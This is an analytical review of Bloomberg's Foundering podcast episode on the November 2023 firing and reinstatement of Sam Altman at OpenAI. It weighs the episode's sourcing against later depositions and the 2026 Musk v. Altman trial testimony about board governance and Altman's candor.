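# Ellen Huet's Foundering podcast on the firing and return of Sam Altman at OpenAI, November 2023

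## The podcast and the company it describes

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four members of its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Late the following Tuesday, he reached a deal to return. *Foundering*, a serialized podcast from Bloomberg Technology, told the company's story in five episodes in June 2024. In the last episode, "Beware the Ides of November", the season's host, the reporter Ellen Huet, reconstructs those five days in 48 minutes.

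Each season of the show covers one drama in the technology industry. Huet also hosted the first, about the office-rental company WeWork, and the page for Bloomberg's *Foundering* lists seasons by her colleagues on Amazon and on the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee. Her OpenAI season, the fifth, is mostly about Altman. She told the podcaster Ed Zitron in his *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024) that she wanted listeners to ask themselves, "Should we trust him?" In an interview for Marketplace's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024), she called the season a "nuanced character study". Bloomberg's trailer was blunter, introducing Altman as a man "dogged by persistent allegations" of manipulation and deceit.

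The podcast's focus on Altman shapes the final episode. It gives a history of the board's decision, but Huet chose and arranged the events for what they reveal about Altman, and some of the people who made the decision hardly appear.

The first two episodes came out together on June 6, 2024, and the others followed weekly. Huet's *OpenAI Part 1* (2024) covers Altman's rise and his habit of forming close bonds with powerful people in Silicon Valley who lent him money and influence. Huet's *OpenAI Part2* (2024) goes back to the company's early years as a research lab and the power struggle in which Elon Musk, its main funder, walked out. Huet's *OpenAI Part 3* (2024) covers the employees who left to found Anthropic, a rival, then the release of ChatGPT and the belief among many people in the industry that AI could wipe out humanity. Huet's *OpenAI Part 4* (2024) examines Altman's proposed remedy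 for the jobs that AI may destroy, a universal basic income (regular cash for everyone, without conditions). Huet's *OpenAI Part 5* (2024) covers the firing and return, and ends with her verdict that Altman is "slippery".

Altman's estranged sister Annie, a subject of parts 3 and 4, told Huet that she had struggled with homelessness and that her family's offers of help came with heavy conditions. Their mother replied that the family loves Annie, has offered her financial support over the years and still offers it.

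Huet's companion article on Altman's career, Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024), appeared on the same day as the first two episodes, and its title sums up the season's view of him. It opens in 2005, when Lowell Winer, head of business development at the phone brand Boost Mobile, took a call about meeting Altman, whom he had never heard of. Altman was running Loopt, a tiny startup he had founded at 19 to help people find nearby friends through the GPS in their phones. He got Winer's attention by citing a referral from Sprint, Boost's parent company. The same year, Altman joined the first group of founders at Y Combinator, which funds and coaches new companies, and by 2014 he was its president. Huet's explanation of how he survived November 2023 draws on this history of nearly twenty years spent collecting allies.

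### Where the account comes from

Huet spent months talking to people who know Altman, including prominent investors and his mentors, according to Bloomberg's summary of Gura's *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI*. Much of what they said stayed off the record. She told Zitron that people would complain about Altman in private but thought doing so publicly was not worth the risk. The final episode therefore tends to attribute its private scenes with phrases such as "a source told us" or "according to our reporting", and the listener never learns how many sources there were or what they had at stake.

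Altman speaks often, but always in recordings from conferences, other podcasts and a press call. Huet told Marketplace that she and her team went through almost two decades of interviews to hear how he had changed. Several of the best clips come from Bloomberg events, where her colleagues Emily Chang and Brad Stone interviewed him.

Two other Bloomberg reporters, Rachel Metz and Shirin Ghaffary, act as commentators and occasionally as witnesses. Ghaffary waited outside OpenAI's offices on the Sunday of the crisis, and Metz taped the 2024 press conference at which the company summarized an outside law firm's review of the firing. They are guessing, like everyone else, about what the directors were thinking, and Ghaffary acknowledges that the full motive of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who turned on Altman, is still unknown.

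Huet credits the *Wall Street Journal* for two details. One is that Altman was in Las Vegas hoping to see a Formula One race when the board dismissed him. The other is that Anna Brockman, the wife of the company's president, had a tearful conversation with Sutskever in OpenAI's lobby and pleaded with him to change his mind.

Huet plays clips from *The TED AI Show* in which Helen Toner, one of the four directors, says Altman lied to the board. Toner made this accusation, the most direct in the episode, in May 2024, about six months after the events. None of the four directors answers a question from Huet on tape. Huet reports that Altman had gone from director to director trying to build support for removing Toner, sometimes misstating what the others thought. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that this account of "back-channeling" differed significantly from Altman's recollection. The company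 did not answer a list of questions about the episode as a whole.

The evidence is more reliable on some subjects than others. It is excellent for Altman's public promises, because anyone can listen to him say on stage that the board could fire him and that this was important. The evidence for the public sequence of announcements and reversals is about as strong, because reporters were following it hour by hour.

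The episode can't prove exactly what Altman said to other directors or whether he meant to deceive them. Toner speaks under her own name, which makes her account considerably more credible, but she was the person Altman allegedly wanted to remove and one of the people who removed him. The most damaging detail comes from an unnamed source, who says Altman invented a colleague's support for getting rid of Toner. That source may have been in the conversation or may have heard about it later. If the source heard the story from Toner, the two accounts aren't independent. OpenAI's reply doesn't help much because it doesn't specify which part of the story Altman remembers differently. Still, on this evidence it seems fair to believe that directors had come to distrust what Altman told them.

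### A business under a nonprofit board

OpenAI's structure allowed four people to dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable startups. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab funded by donations. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, benefits all of humanity. Musk had pledged most of the money, close to a billion dollars, and when he left in 2018 the lab needed another source to pay for the enormous amounts of computing power used to train its models. Altman, who became chief executive soon after Musk's departure, later said that OpenAI had tried to raise enough as a nonprofit and failed.

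His answer, in 2019, was to create a for-profit company under the nonprofit. It could sell stakes to investors and give equity to employees, like any startup. The nonprofit's board kept control, including the power to appoint and dismiss the chief executive. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, pointed out that most boards answer to investors, but under OpenAI's charter the directors were to represent the interests of "humanity". Huet adds that they could have dissolved the company if they saw fit.

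Investors accepted a cap on their returns, which OpenAI said it negotiated with each of them in advance, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. The best-known cap is 100 times the investment, so somebody who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. That is a generous limit, since all of OpenAI was valued at $86 billion in November 2023, less than the $100 billion that the cap would allow on a $1 billion investment. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became much more valuable, and until then the board's control was the effective constraint in the design.

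Other rules limited the directors' financial conflicts of interest. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake in the for-profit at any one time, and only those without a stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman held no equity, which Huet attributes to a rule connected with the nonprofit. The board was also responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. A lot of money depended on that decision, because the company's license to Microsoft covered only pre-AGI technology.

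Microsoft, the main investor, put in $1 billion in 2019, and by 2024 its total had passed $13 billion, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. In return it got a share of future profits, up to the cap, but no seat on the nonprofit board. It had no vote on Altman's dismissal, and the directors told Microsoft only minutes before they told him.

On paper, investors had no say in OpenAI's governance. In practice, the company ran on Microsoft's computers, and Huet says that after the 2019 deal it was "in many ways an arm of Microsoft". She also says that a for-profit under a nonprofit board "sounds a little unstable". Huet had the benefit of hindsight in June 2024, but the design itself showed the weakness. The directors could remove the chief executive without asking the investors or the staff, but they couldn't make either group carry on without him.

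OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. On October 28, 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh its stated mission alongside profit, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; his closest ally, Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman; and Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist. Altman had been on the board since 2015, when he and Musk were the only directors, according to Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. The other three members were from outside the company: Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo,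 the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora.

Removing Altman took four votes on a board of six. Brockman would presumably have sided with Altman, so all four of the other directors had to agree. If one had backed out, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have kept his job. Sutskever's surprising part in the plan was therefore decisive, since the three outside directors could not have removed Altman without him. McCauley's and D'Angelo's votes were just as necessary, though a listener to the final episode would hardly guess it.

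Huet develops only two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman as full characters, Toner and Sutskever. The episode opens with Toner and a research paper that annoyed Altman, and she returns near the end to accuse him. Sutskever has been in the story since part 2, where he plays the piano, paints, and imagines a future Earth covered in solar panels and data centers. In the finale he is the old friend who officiated at Brockman's wedding and then helped remove him from the board. D'Angelo is never named, and McCauley is named only once, when she and Toner issue a joint statement after the law firm's review. In the scene where the directors lose their seats, she is only "another board member who voted against Sam".

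The medium may be part of the reason. Toner and Sutskever had given talks and interviews that a producer could cut into an episode, and podcasts tend to feature people who are on tape. Still, the gap matters most with D'Angelo, who had a business connection that listeners might have wanted to weigh. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, let its users build custom bots on OpenAI's models. Search Engine Journal reported that people in an online discussion during the crisis wondered whether OpenAI's own custom chatbots had caused friction. That was speculation, and the connection may have had nothing to do with his vote.

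Of the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reinstates Altman as CEO with changes to the governing board* (2023) lists him on the new board with Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Because he served on both boards, D'Angelo could probably say more than anyone about what the directors believed before the firing and what they were willing to accept after it.

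## Why the four directors fired Altman

Huet traces the firing to a research paper that Toner co-wrote in October 2023 and to Altman's efforts to remove her over it. The directors compared notes, concluded that he was manipulating them, and fired him instead. Later testimony supports most of this sequence but indicates that it began earlier, since Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year.

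### Toner's paper

*Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels for her Georgetown research center, is mostly about how governments can show others that they mean what they say about AI. It proposes the use of "costly signals", which are statements or actions that will make the sender lose money, reputation or political standing if it backs down. A government might send one by making a public promise, or by paying up front for something like a large testing program. Of the paper's three case studies, one is about military AI and another is about AI and democratic values. OpenAI comes up in the third, which is about how companies release large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

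The paper discusses the "system card" that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023, a document describing the model's risks. In the paper's view, researchers had liked the card, but it had done less to convince a wider audience of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. ChatGPT had created a sense of urgency at the big technology companies, and Google had set up a "green lane" to speed products through its reviews. In the paper's view, this looked "strikingly similar" to the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid. The paper was more favorable to Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something comparable, and so had avoided "frantic corner-cutting" at the cost of some revenue.

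Huet calls the paper's comment on OpenAI "pretty benign". That is fair for an academic paper, though a chief executive could reasonably mind hearing it from one of his own directors. The paper's authors wrote that OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as an inconspicuous "research preview", built on a model that its customers were already using widely. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* overstates their criticism by reporting that they accused OpenAI of deliberately fueling the hype about AI.

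They may have been too generous. People interviewed for Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* recalled that Altman heard rumors about Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022 and told staff to release one as quickly as possible. One recalled having two weeks to ship it. If these accounts are right, OpenAI was already racing Anthropic when it released ChatGPT.

### The push to remove Toner

Altman wrote in an email, which the *New York Times* saw and Futurism summarized, that he had reprimanded Toner because her paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as academic work but told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of it better.

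The serious allegation is that Altman afterwards misrepresented some directors to others as wanting Toner out. A source told Charles Duhigg of *The New Yorker*, whose reporting The Decoder summarized, that the directors discovered this when they talked to one another. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative. He regarded it all as normal, healthy boardroom debate.

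Sutskever later complicated the story in a sworn deposition on October 1, 2025, which a blogger posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said he had found Toner's article a strange thing for a director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He had discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it.

Altman could therefore have truthfully told other directors that one of their colleagues wanted Toner to go. A source told Huet that Altman had claimed the support of someone who was actually on Toner's side. That could still be true, since the source may have meant a different director, but there is more room for a misunderstanding than the episode suggests. The alliances also changed quickly. Toner's paper came out in October, and by November 17 Sutskever had joined her in voting to dismiss Altman.

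### The secret plan and the call

The four directors met without Brockman and told almost nobody. They suspected that Altman would outmaneuver them if he found out. Sutskever said in the deposition that he had sent his written complaints only to the three outside directors because, if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he feared leaks.

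On the evening of Thursday, November 16, Altman spoke at an international conference in San Francisco and then to a group of artists in Oakland. That night Sutskever texted him asking to talk at noon the next day. Huet says Altman had no reason to suspect anything. When he joined the video call, Sutskever and the three outside directors were waiting, and Sutskever told him he was fired.

The call with Altman was short. Sutskever texted Brockman at 12:19, and at 12:23 Brockman joined a separate call, where the directors told him they had fired Altman and were removing Brockman from the board. OpenAI then published its announcement. Brockman resigned from the company in solidarity, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

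### What "not consistently candid" meant

The board said in its statement that, after a "deliberative review process", it had concluded that Altman's lack of candor was hindering its ability to do its job, and that it no longer had confidence in him. It gave no examples. An internal memo told staff that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance", but did not explain what had prompted it. People online speculated about the reason, and the most popular theory was that Sutskever had seen some alarming advance in the lab.

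Toner rejected that kind of explanation in a post on X after leaving the board. She wrote that the decision had been about the board's ability to "effectively supervise the company", and that the directors had not wanted to slow its work (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

Huet concludes that "we may never know exactly what they were referring to." This is too pessimistic, because Toner had given examples a month before the episode came out, in the same *TED AI Show* interview that Huet plays clips from.

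The best-known complaint is that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). According to Toner's own paper, the November 2022 release was a low-key preview of technology that OpenAI's customers already had, so a chief executive might not have thought to tell the board about it. The omission sounds terrible now because ChatGPT became so important. It is decent evidence that Altman kept his directors poorly informed, but weak evidence that he meant to deceive them.

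Toner also said that Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund. This omission is harder to excuse because the directors were supposed to police conflicts of interest, and Altman often told audiences that he had no equity in OpenAI. Legally owning the fund doesn't necessarily mean that he stood to profit from it, but the directors couldn't look into whether he did if they didn't know he owned it.

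Her third example is more serious because it involves false information rather than silence. She said that Altman had misinformed the board about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, describes what may be one such case. According to the summary, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman may have been careless rather than dishonest, but a board that relies on its chief executive for such information can't supervise safety if the information is wrong.

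OpenAI did not respond when Hetzner asked for comment on the interview. Toner said Altman tended to answer the board's concerns with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" or by suggesting that somebody had misinterpreted him. Some of those explanations may well have been true, but she argued that after years of them, the four directors no longer believed him.

She also said that two executives had given screenshots and documents to the board and had described "psychological abuse" by Altman. In June 2024, almost nobody outside the company had seen any of that material. Some of it has since emerged in court.

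### The WilmerHale review

As part of the deal for Altman's return, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, the company announced that the lawyers had found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him and Brockman, and gave Altman back his board seat.

In the episode, Rachel Metz says Altman was "cleared of wrongdoing", which goes further than the lawyers' finding. A board may have good grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to, so the lawyers' conclusion would still make sense if all of Toner's examples were accurate. Metz does warn that the summary of the investigation "was not super specific", and her colleague Shirin Ghaffary points out that reporters never saw the full investigation.

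As far as the public record shows, nobody else outside OpenAI has either. The company had no obligation to publish the details and kept them private. In an April 2026 investigation of Altman, *The New Yorker* reported that many employees and executives had expected a written report, which never appeared. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, but someone involved disputed this. Sutskever, whom the lawyers interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the investigation. He said he had been too far removed from it to judge its integrity.

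Toner and McCauley responded to the announcement with a joint statement, which said they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to oversight "should be unacceptable". Huet takes this to mean that deception and manipulation played a big part in their decision, and it is hard to read the statement any other way. Altman told reporters that he believed a former board member had been harming OpenAI, but that he wished he had handled the situation with "more grace and care".

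### Sutskever's memos

In June 2024 outsiders could only guess why Sutskever had turned on Altman, and Huet suggests he may have acted on his beliefs about AI safety. Much more came out through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever gave a deposition in the case.

Sutskever had written a long memo for the three outside directors, alleging on its first page that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. When Musk's lawyer asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever replied, "Termination." Someone on the board had asked him for the memo, most likely D'Angelo, who also asked whether he had screenshots. D'Angelo therefore played a larger part in preparing the case against Altman than the episode suggests.

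Accounts of the memo's length differ, probably because they count different things. Sutskever agreed in the deposition that it was 52 pages long, while *The New Yorker* described a dossier of about 70 pages. Sutskever also wrote a separate memo criticizing Brockman, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, describes the magazine's 70 pages as a case against both men. The page numbers in the court exhibit are consistent with 52 pages on Altman alone. The lawyers call page 529 the second page and later discuss page 570, so that memo had at least 43 pages.

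Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. In the final episode she appears only as the interim chief executive, yet the written case against Altman depended heavily on her. It included an accusation that he lied to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, and an account of "subtle retaliation" after she gave Altman critical feedback.

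The deposition also showed that Sutskever had checked little of this. He had not asked Kwon about the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and he didn't know if the model had gone through the review or if Altman had opposed it. He had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, relying on Murati's account of a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never spoke to Lightcap. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he hadn't approached the people he named, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested that the board speak to some of them but did not know if anyone had.

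He now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". But when the lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo matter, he said no.

The charges also varied in kind. Sutskever said Altman had told him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run, which is at least an allegation of dishonesty. He also said that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these terms. That sounds more like indecision, or a wish to avoid a fight, than lying.

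The memo largely explains Sutskever's motives. He thought that Altman lied to his executives and played them off against each other, and that he should be fired for it. Sutskever also had a personal grievance, since the Pachocki episode concerned his own position, and Bloomberg News reported that Altman had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023. He was concerned about safety too, and according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to safe AGI". He may not have seen these as separate complaints, because a scientist who expects AGI has reason to care whether the person in charge of it tells the truth.

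His deposition doesn't support Republic World's further claim that he had spent about a year gathering evidence. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it hadn't been feasible. He had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several board members had left, including Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd.

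Toner said in her 2024 interview that the directors were already talking seriously about firing Altman when he began lobbying against her over her paper. Sutskever's doubts were older still. Huet says the paper "helped kick off all of this", but the quarrel over it gave the directors a fresh example of behavior that already worried them. It may also have given them a reason to hurry, since without Toner their majority would have shrunk to three votes against two.

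### The trial

The case reached a jury in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Toner testified by video that the decision began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026). She said there was "no one single cause", but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Sutskever confirmed that he had written the memo. Murati, also on video, said that Altman had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

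Altman took the stand on May 12. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, opened his cross-examination by asking Altman if he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," Altman said. Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," and told the court he disagreed with them.

The witnesses against Altman were not fully independent. Murati supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo, so it adds little to her own testimony except where Sutskever describes his own dealings with Altman. Toner's complaints about ChatGPT and the startup fund are separate evidence, since they concern what the board did and didn't hear. Toner had a reputation to defend, having lost her board seat over the firing. Sutskever arguably had reason to back away from his criticism, because he had supported Altman's return within days of the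 firing, still owned a stake in OpenAI when he gave his deposition, and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he stood by his memo's central charge as his honest view at the time.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found for OpenAI and its executives because Musk had brought his claims too late. The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board.

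## How Altman returned in five days

By noon on Friday, November 17, the four directors had a majority, a short public statement and an interim chief executive, but no permanent successor to Altman. Within days, investors, Microsoft and most of the staff wanted him back.

Huet presents the return as a feat by Altman, who "grappled his way into a dominant position". Messages and testimony released since the podcast support most of her sequence of events. They also suggest a larger role for Microsoft than she describes, and they show Altman accepting a settlement he disliked.

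### Friday: a few minutes' notice

The directors told Murati on Thursday night that they were about to fire Altman. The next day she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman, according to court filings reviewed by the technology news site GeekWire. Scott wrote to colleagues that she "sounded like she had been run over by a truck". The filings support Huet's account that Microsoft heard a few minutes before Altman. Nadella's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026 differed slightly. Windows Central reported him saying that he learned of the firing only after the fact, when someone pulled him out of a meeting. He may have meant after the directors had decided, and either way Microsoft had no time to object.

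Brockman resigned that day, and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, left with a handful of other researchers. At a staff meeting, Sutskever defended the firing and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He said in his 2025 deposition that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", but according to Scott, a "whole horde" of them told Altman and Brockman that they would resign.

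### Saturday: who first proposed his return

Huet says that Altman and Brockman expected on Friday to start a new company, and that on Saturday investors and employees began pressing the directors to reverse their decision. Altman, however, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that he had not really thought about returning until "some board members called me the next morning". According to the Daily Journal, he told the jury the same thing in 2026 and offered it as a reason to doubt that his lack of candor fully explained the firing. He said he had been so upset that he almost didn't go back.

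A text exchange gives Altman's account some support. At 7:42 on Saturday morning Nadella asked if he was free to talk, and Altman replied that he was on a board call. "Call when done," Nadella wrote. "I have one idea." So Altman was probably talking to directors early that day. But the exchange doesn't show what they wanted from him, and "some board members" could mean one or two people sounding him out. By that night the board was vetting other candidates for his job, which would be odd if it had already invited him back.

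Brockman's recollection fits Altman's claim that he had accepted the decision. In an interview summarized in Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, Brockman describes planning a backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house that same morning. But a new company that is ready to hire is also useful in a negotiation.

The investors couldn't dismiss directors, but they could pressure them by refusing to go ahead with deals that the company and its employees were counting on. Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft and Thrive Capital, which was leading a planned purchase of employees' shares, wanted Altman reinstated. The Verge reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let him return, but they missed the deadline to do so.

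### Sunday: the search for somebody else

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. The directors could not rely even on Murati, their interim chief executive, who planned to rehire both men and discussed it with D'Angelo.

At a meeting after the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's deposition, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his own answer at that point was "definitely 'No'".

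Her answer is more reasonable than it sounds, because the directors owed their duty to humanity rather than to the company, and a board that can never let the company fail has much less power over it. But destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if its employees then did safer work, and by that weekend many of them were ready to follow Altman.

The directors also considered a proposal for Anthropic, a rival, to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever testified that the proposal was made on Saturday or Sunday, and that he didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister and co-founder, Daniela, joined a call with the board. Drew reported in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement".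 It also raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify, and the talks ended very quickly.

News reports in 2023 said that Amodei turned the idea down, which fits Sutskever's version if Amodei declined because of the obstacles. Sutskever remembered the other directors as much more open to a merger than he was, and Toner as the most supportive. He was "very unhappy" about the plan, so his recollection may not represent her position fairly. He confirmed the talks at the trial, where he said he had been "not excited" about merging with another company, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged* (2026). The episode leaves out the merger talks, which would have changed the story because they suggest that some directors preferred giving up OpenAI's independence to taking Altman back.

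Late on Sunday the board named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. At least two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. Shear had been in the first Y Combinator group with Altman. Huet plays a 2023 clip in which Shear compares superintelligent AI to a "universe destroying bomb", a view that may have appealed to directors worried about safety. Dozens of employees responded to his appointment by announcing that they were quitting.

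### Microsoft's offer

That night Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI team. Microsoft would also hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday morning, Meyer (2023) wrote in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that the two men "now work for Microsoft".

Microsoft had begun preparing more than a day earlier. At 8:25 on Saturday evening, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that the company's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. He promised to "support Sam in whatever way is needed", and Altman replied "kk".

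Huet reports Microsoft's offer but spends little time on why it mattered so much. A threat of mass resignation is usually hard to believe, because each employee would give up a salary and unvested shares, and would look foolish if everyone else stayed. Microsoft removed most of that risk by offering people who left a job with the same boss and many of the same colleagues, at a company that already ran OpenAI's computers and held a license to its technology. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would lose.

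The offer also weakened the directors' case for holding out. If they thought Altman was unfit to lead the development of AGI, keeping him out of OpenAI helped only as long as he couldn't do the same work elsewhere. After Sunday night, if they refused to reinstate him, he would probably run much the same team inside Microsoft, where the nonprofit board had no authority over him.

Microsoft didn't want that outcome either. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that losing those people to a competitor would have been worse. The directors could perhaps have tested whether he would really hire them, but they would have risked being left with an almost empty company.

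By Monday Nadella was also asking for changes to the board itself. "Surprises are bad," he said, but he left open whether Microsoft would seek a seat (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). He was still irritated at the trial, where he called the handling of the firing "amateur city" and said the directors had never given him clear answers about their reasons, according to Courthouse News.

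### Monday: the employees' letter

At about 1:30 on Monday morning, a group of employees drafted a letter to the board. They wrote that the directors had shown they weren't capable of leading the company by firing Altman without an adequate explanation, and threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. About 745 of roughly 770 employees, or 97 percent, eventually signed.

Huet gives three explanations for that number. One is loyalty. Employees filled X with the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and Altman and Brockman answered with heart emojis. Another is peer pressure, since it is hard to hold out when nearly all of your colleagues have signed.

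The third is money. OpenAI had been organizing a tender offer, a sale in which employees could sell some of their shares to investors, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Some investors were saying that they might not go through with it unless Altman came back. Huet's colleague Shirin Ghaffary says the sale could have created a class of "basically overnight millionaires", who were now watching a house or an early retirement slip away. An employee with no strong feelings about Altman therefore had a good reason to sign. (After he returned, The Information reported that the sale would go ahead.)

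The number of signatures doesn't show how much each motive contributed. The early signatures are better evidence of conviction than the late ones, because a person who signs after 600 colleagues risks almost nothing. Huet also gives too little weight to the employees' complaint that the board hadn't explained the firing. The directors had asked them to accept losing a popular leader, and possibly a fortune, with one vague phrase as the only explanation.

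Anna Makanju, an OpenAI executive, said on the Davos panel with Altman that the employees had wanted him back and that outside forces had not orchestrated their revolt. The posts on X seemed "organic and fast moving and sincere" to Rachel Metz.

*The New Yorker*'s 2026 investigation described a more organized effort. Altman had gathered advisers at his house in San Francisco, including lawyers, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to be active on social media, and Chesky sent a journalist negative information about the board. None of this is in the episode. But Scott was writing about the "whole horde" of loyal employees that weekend, before the letter existed. Altman's advisers probably encouraged a revolt that would have happened anyway, although they may have made it bigger and faster.

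### Sutskever changes sides

Sutskever was one of the signatories. "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions," he wrote on X that morning, adding that he had never intended to harm OpenAI. Although he was still a board member, he was now threatening to quit unless the board resigned, Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman, says*.

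In the episode, Ilya Sutskever's colleagues wear him down. Of the four board members who fired Altman, only Sutskever worked at OpenAI, so he had to face its employees in person. They were furious and couldn't understand why he wouldn't give his reason if he had a good one. He invited them to a meeting on Sunday, but hardly anybody came. That evening Anna Brockman tearfully pleaded with him in the lobby. Huet suggests that the support for Altman may have swayed him, or that he may have given in because he could see he was losing.

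Sutskever testified that he reversed his position because he felt "the company would be destroyed" otherwise, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial*. Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site, reports that he also called the reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* applies that phrase to the firing instead. The phrase seems to fit the reversal better, because both outlets report it alongside his fear that OpenAI would be destroyed.

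His testimony undercuts one part of the episode. Ghaffary imagines him facing heavy mockery online, but according to Reuters, he said he had avoided the internet for most of the weekend and didn't know at first about Microsoft's plans. Calcalist adds that he was initially unaware of the employee revolt. He can't have stayed unaware for long, because a meeting on Sunday was empty and executives were warning the board of collapse. Those events probably affected him more than anything on X.

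Otherwise the two accounts are fairly consistent, since his colleagues' anger was what made the company's collapse seem likely. A less flattering possibility is that he was protecting his shares, which Reuters reported were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial. He said in the deposition that he had not been concerned about losing them. That can't be checked, but he had the same shares at stake when he helped start the crisis.

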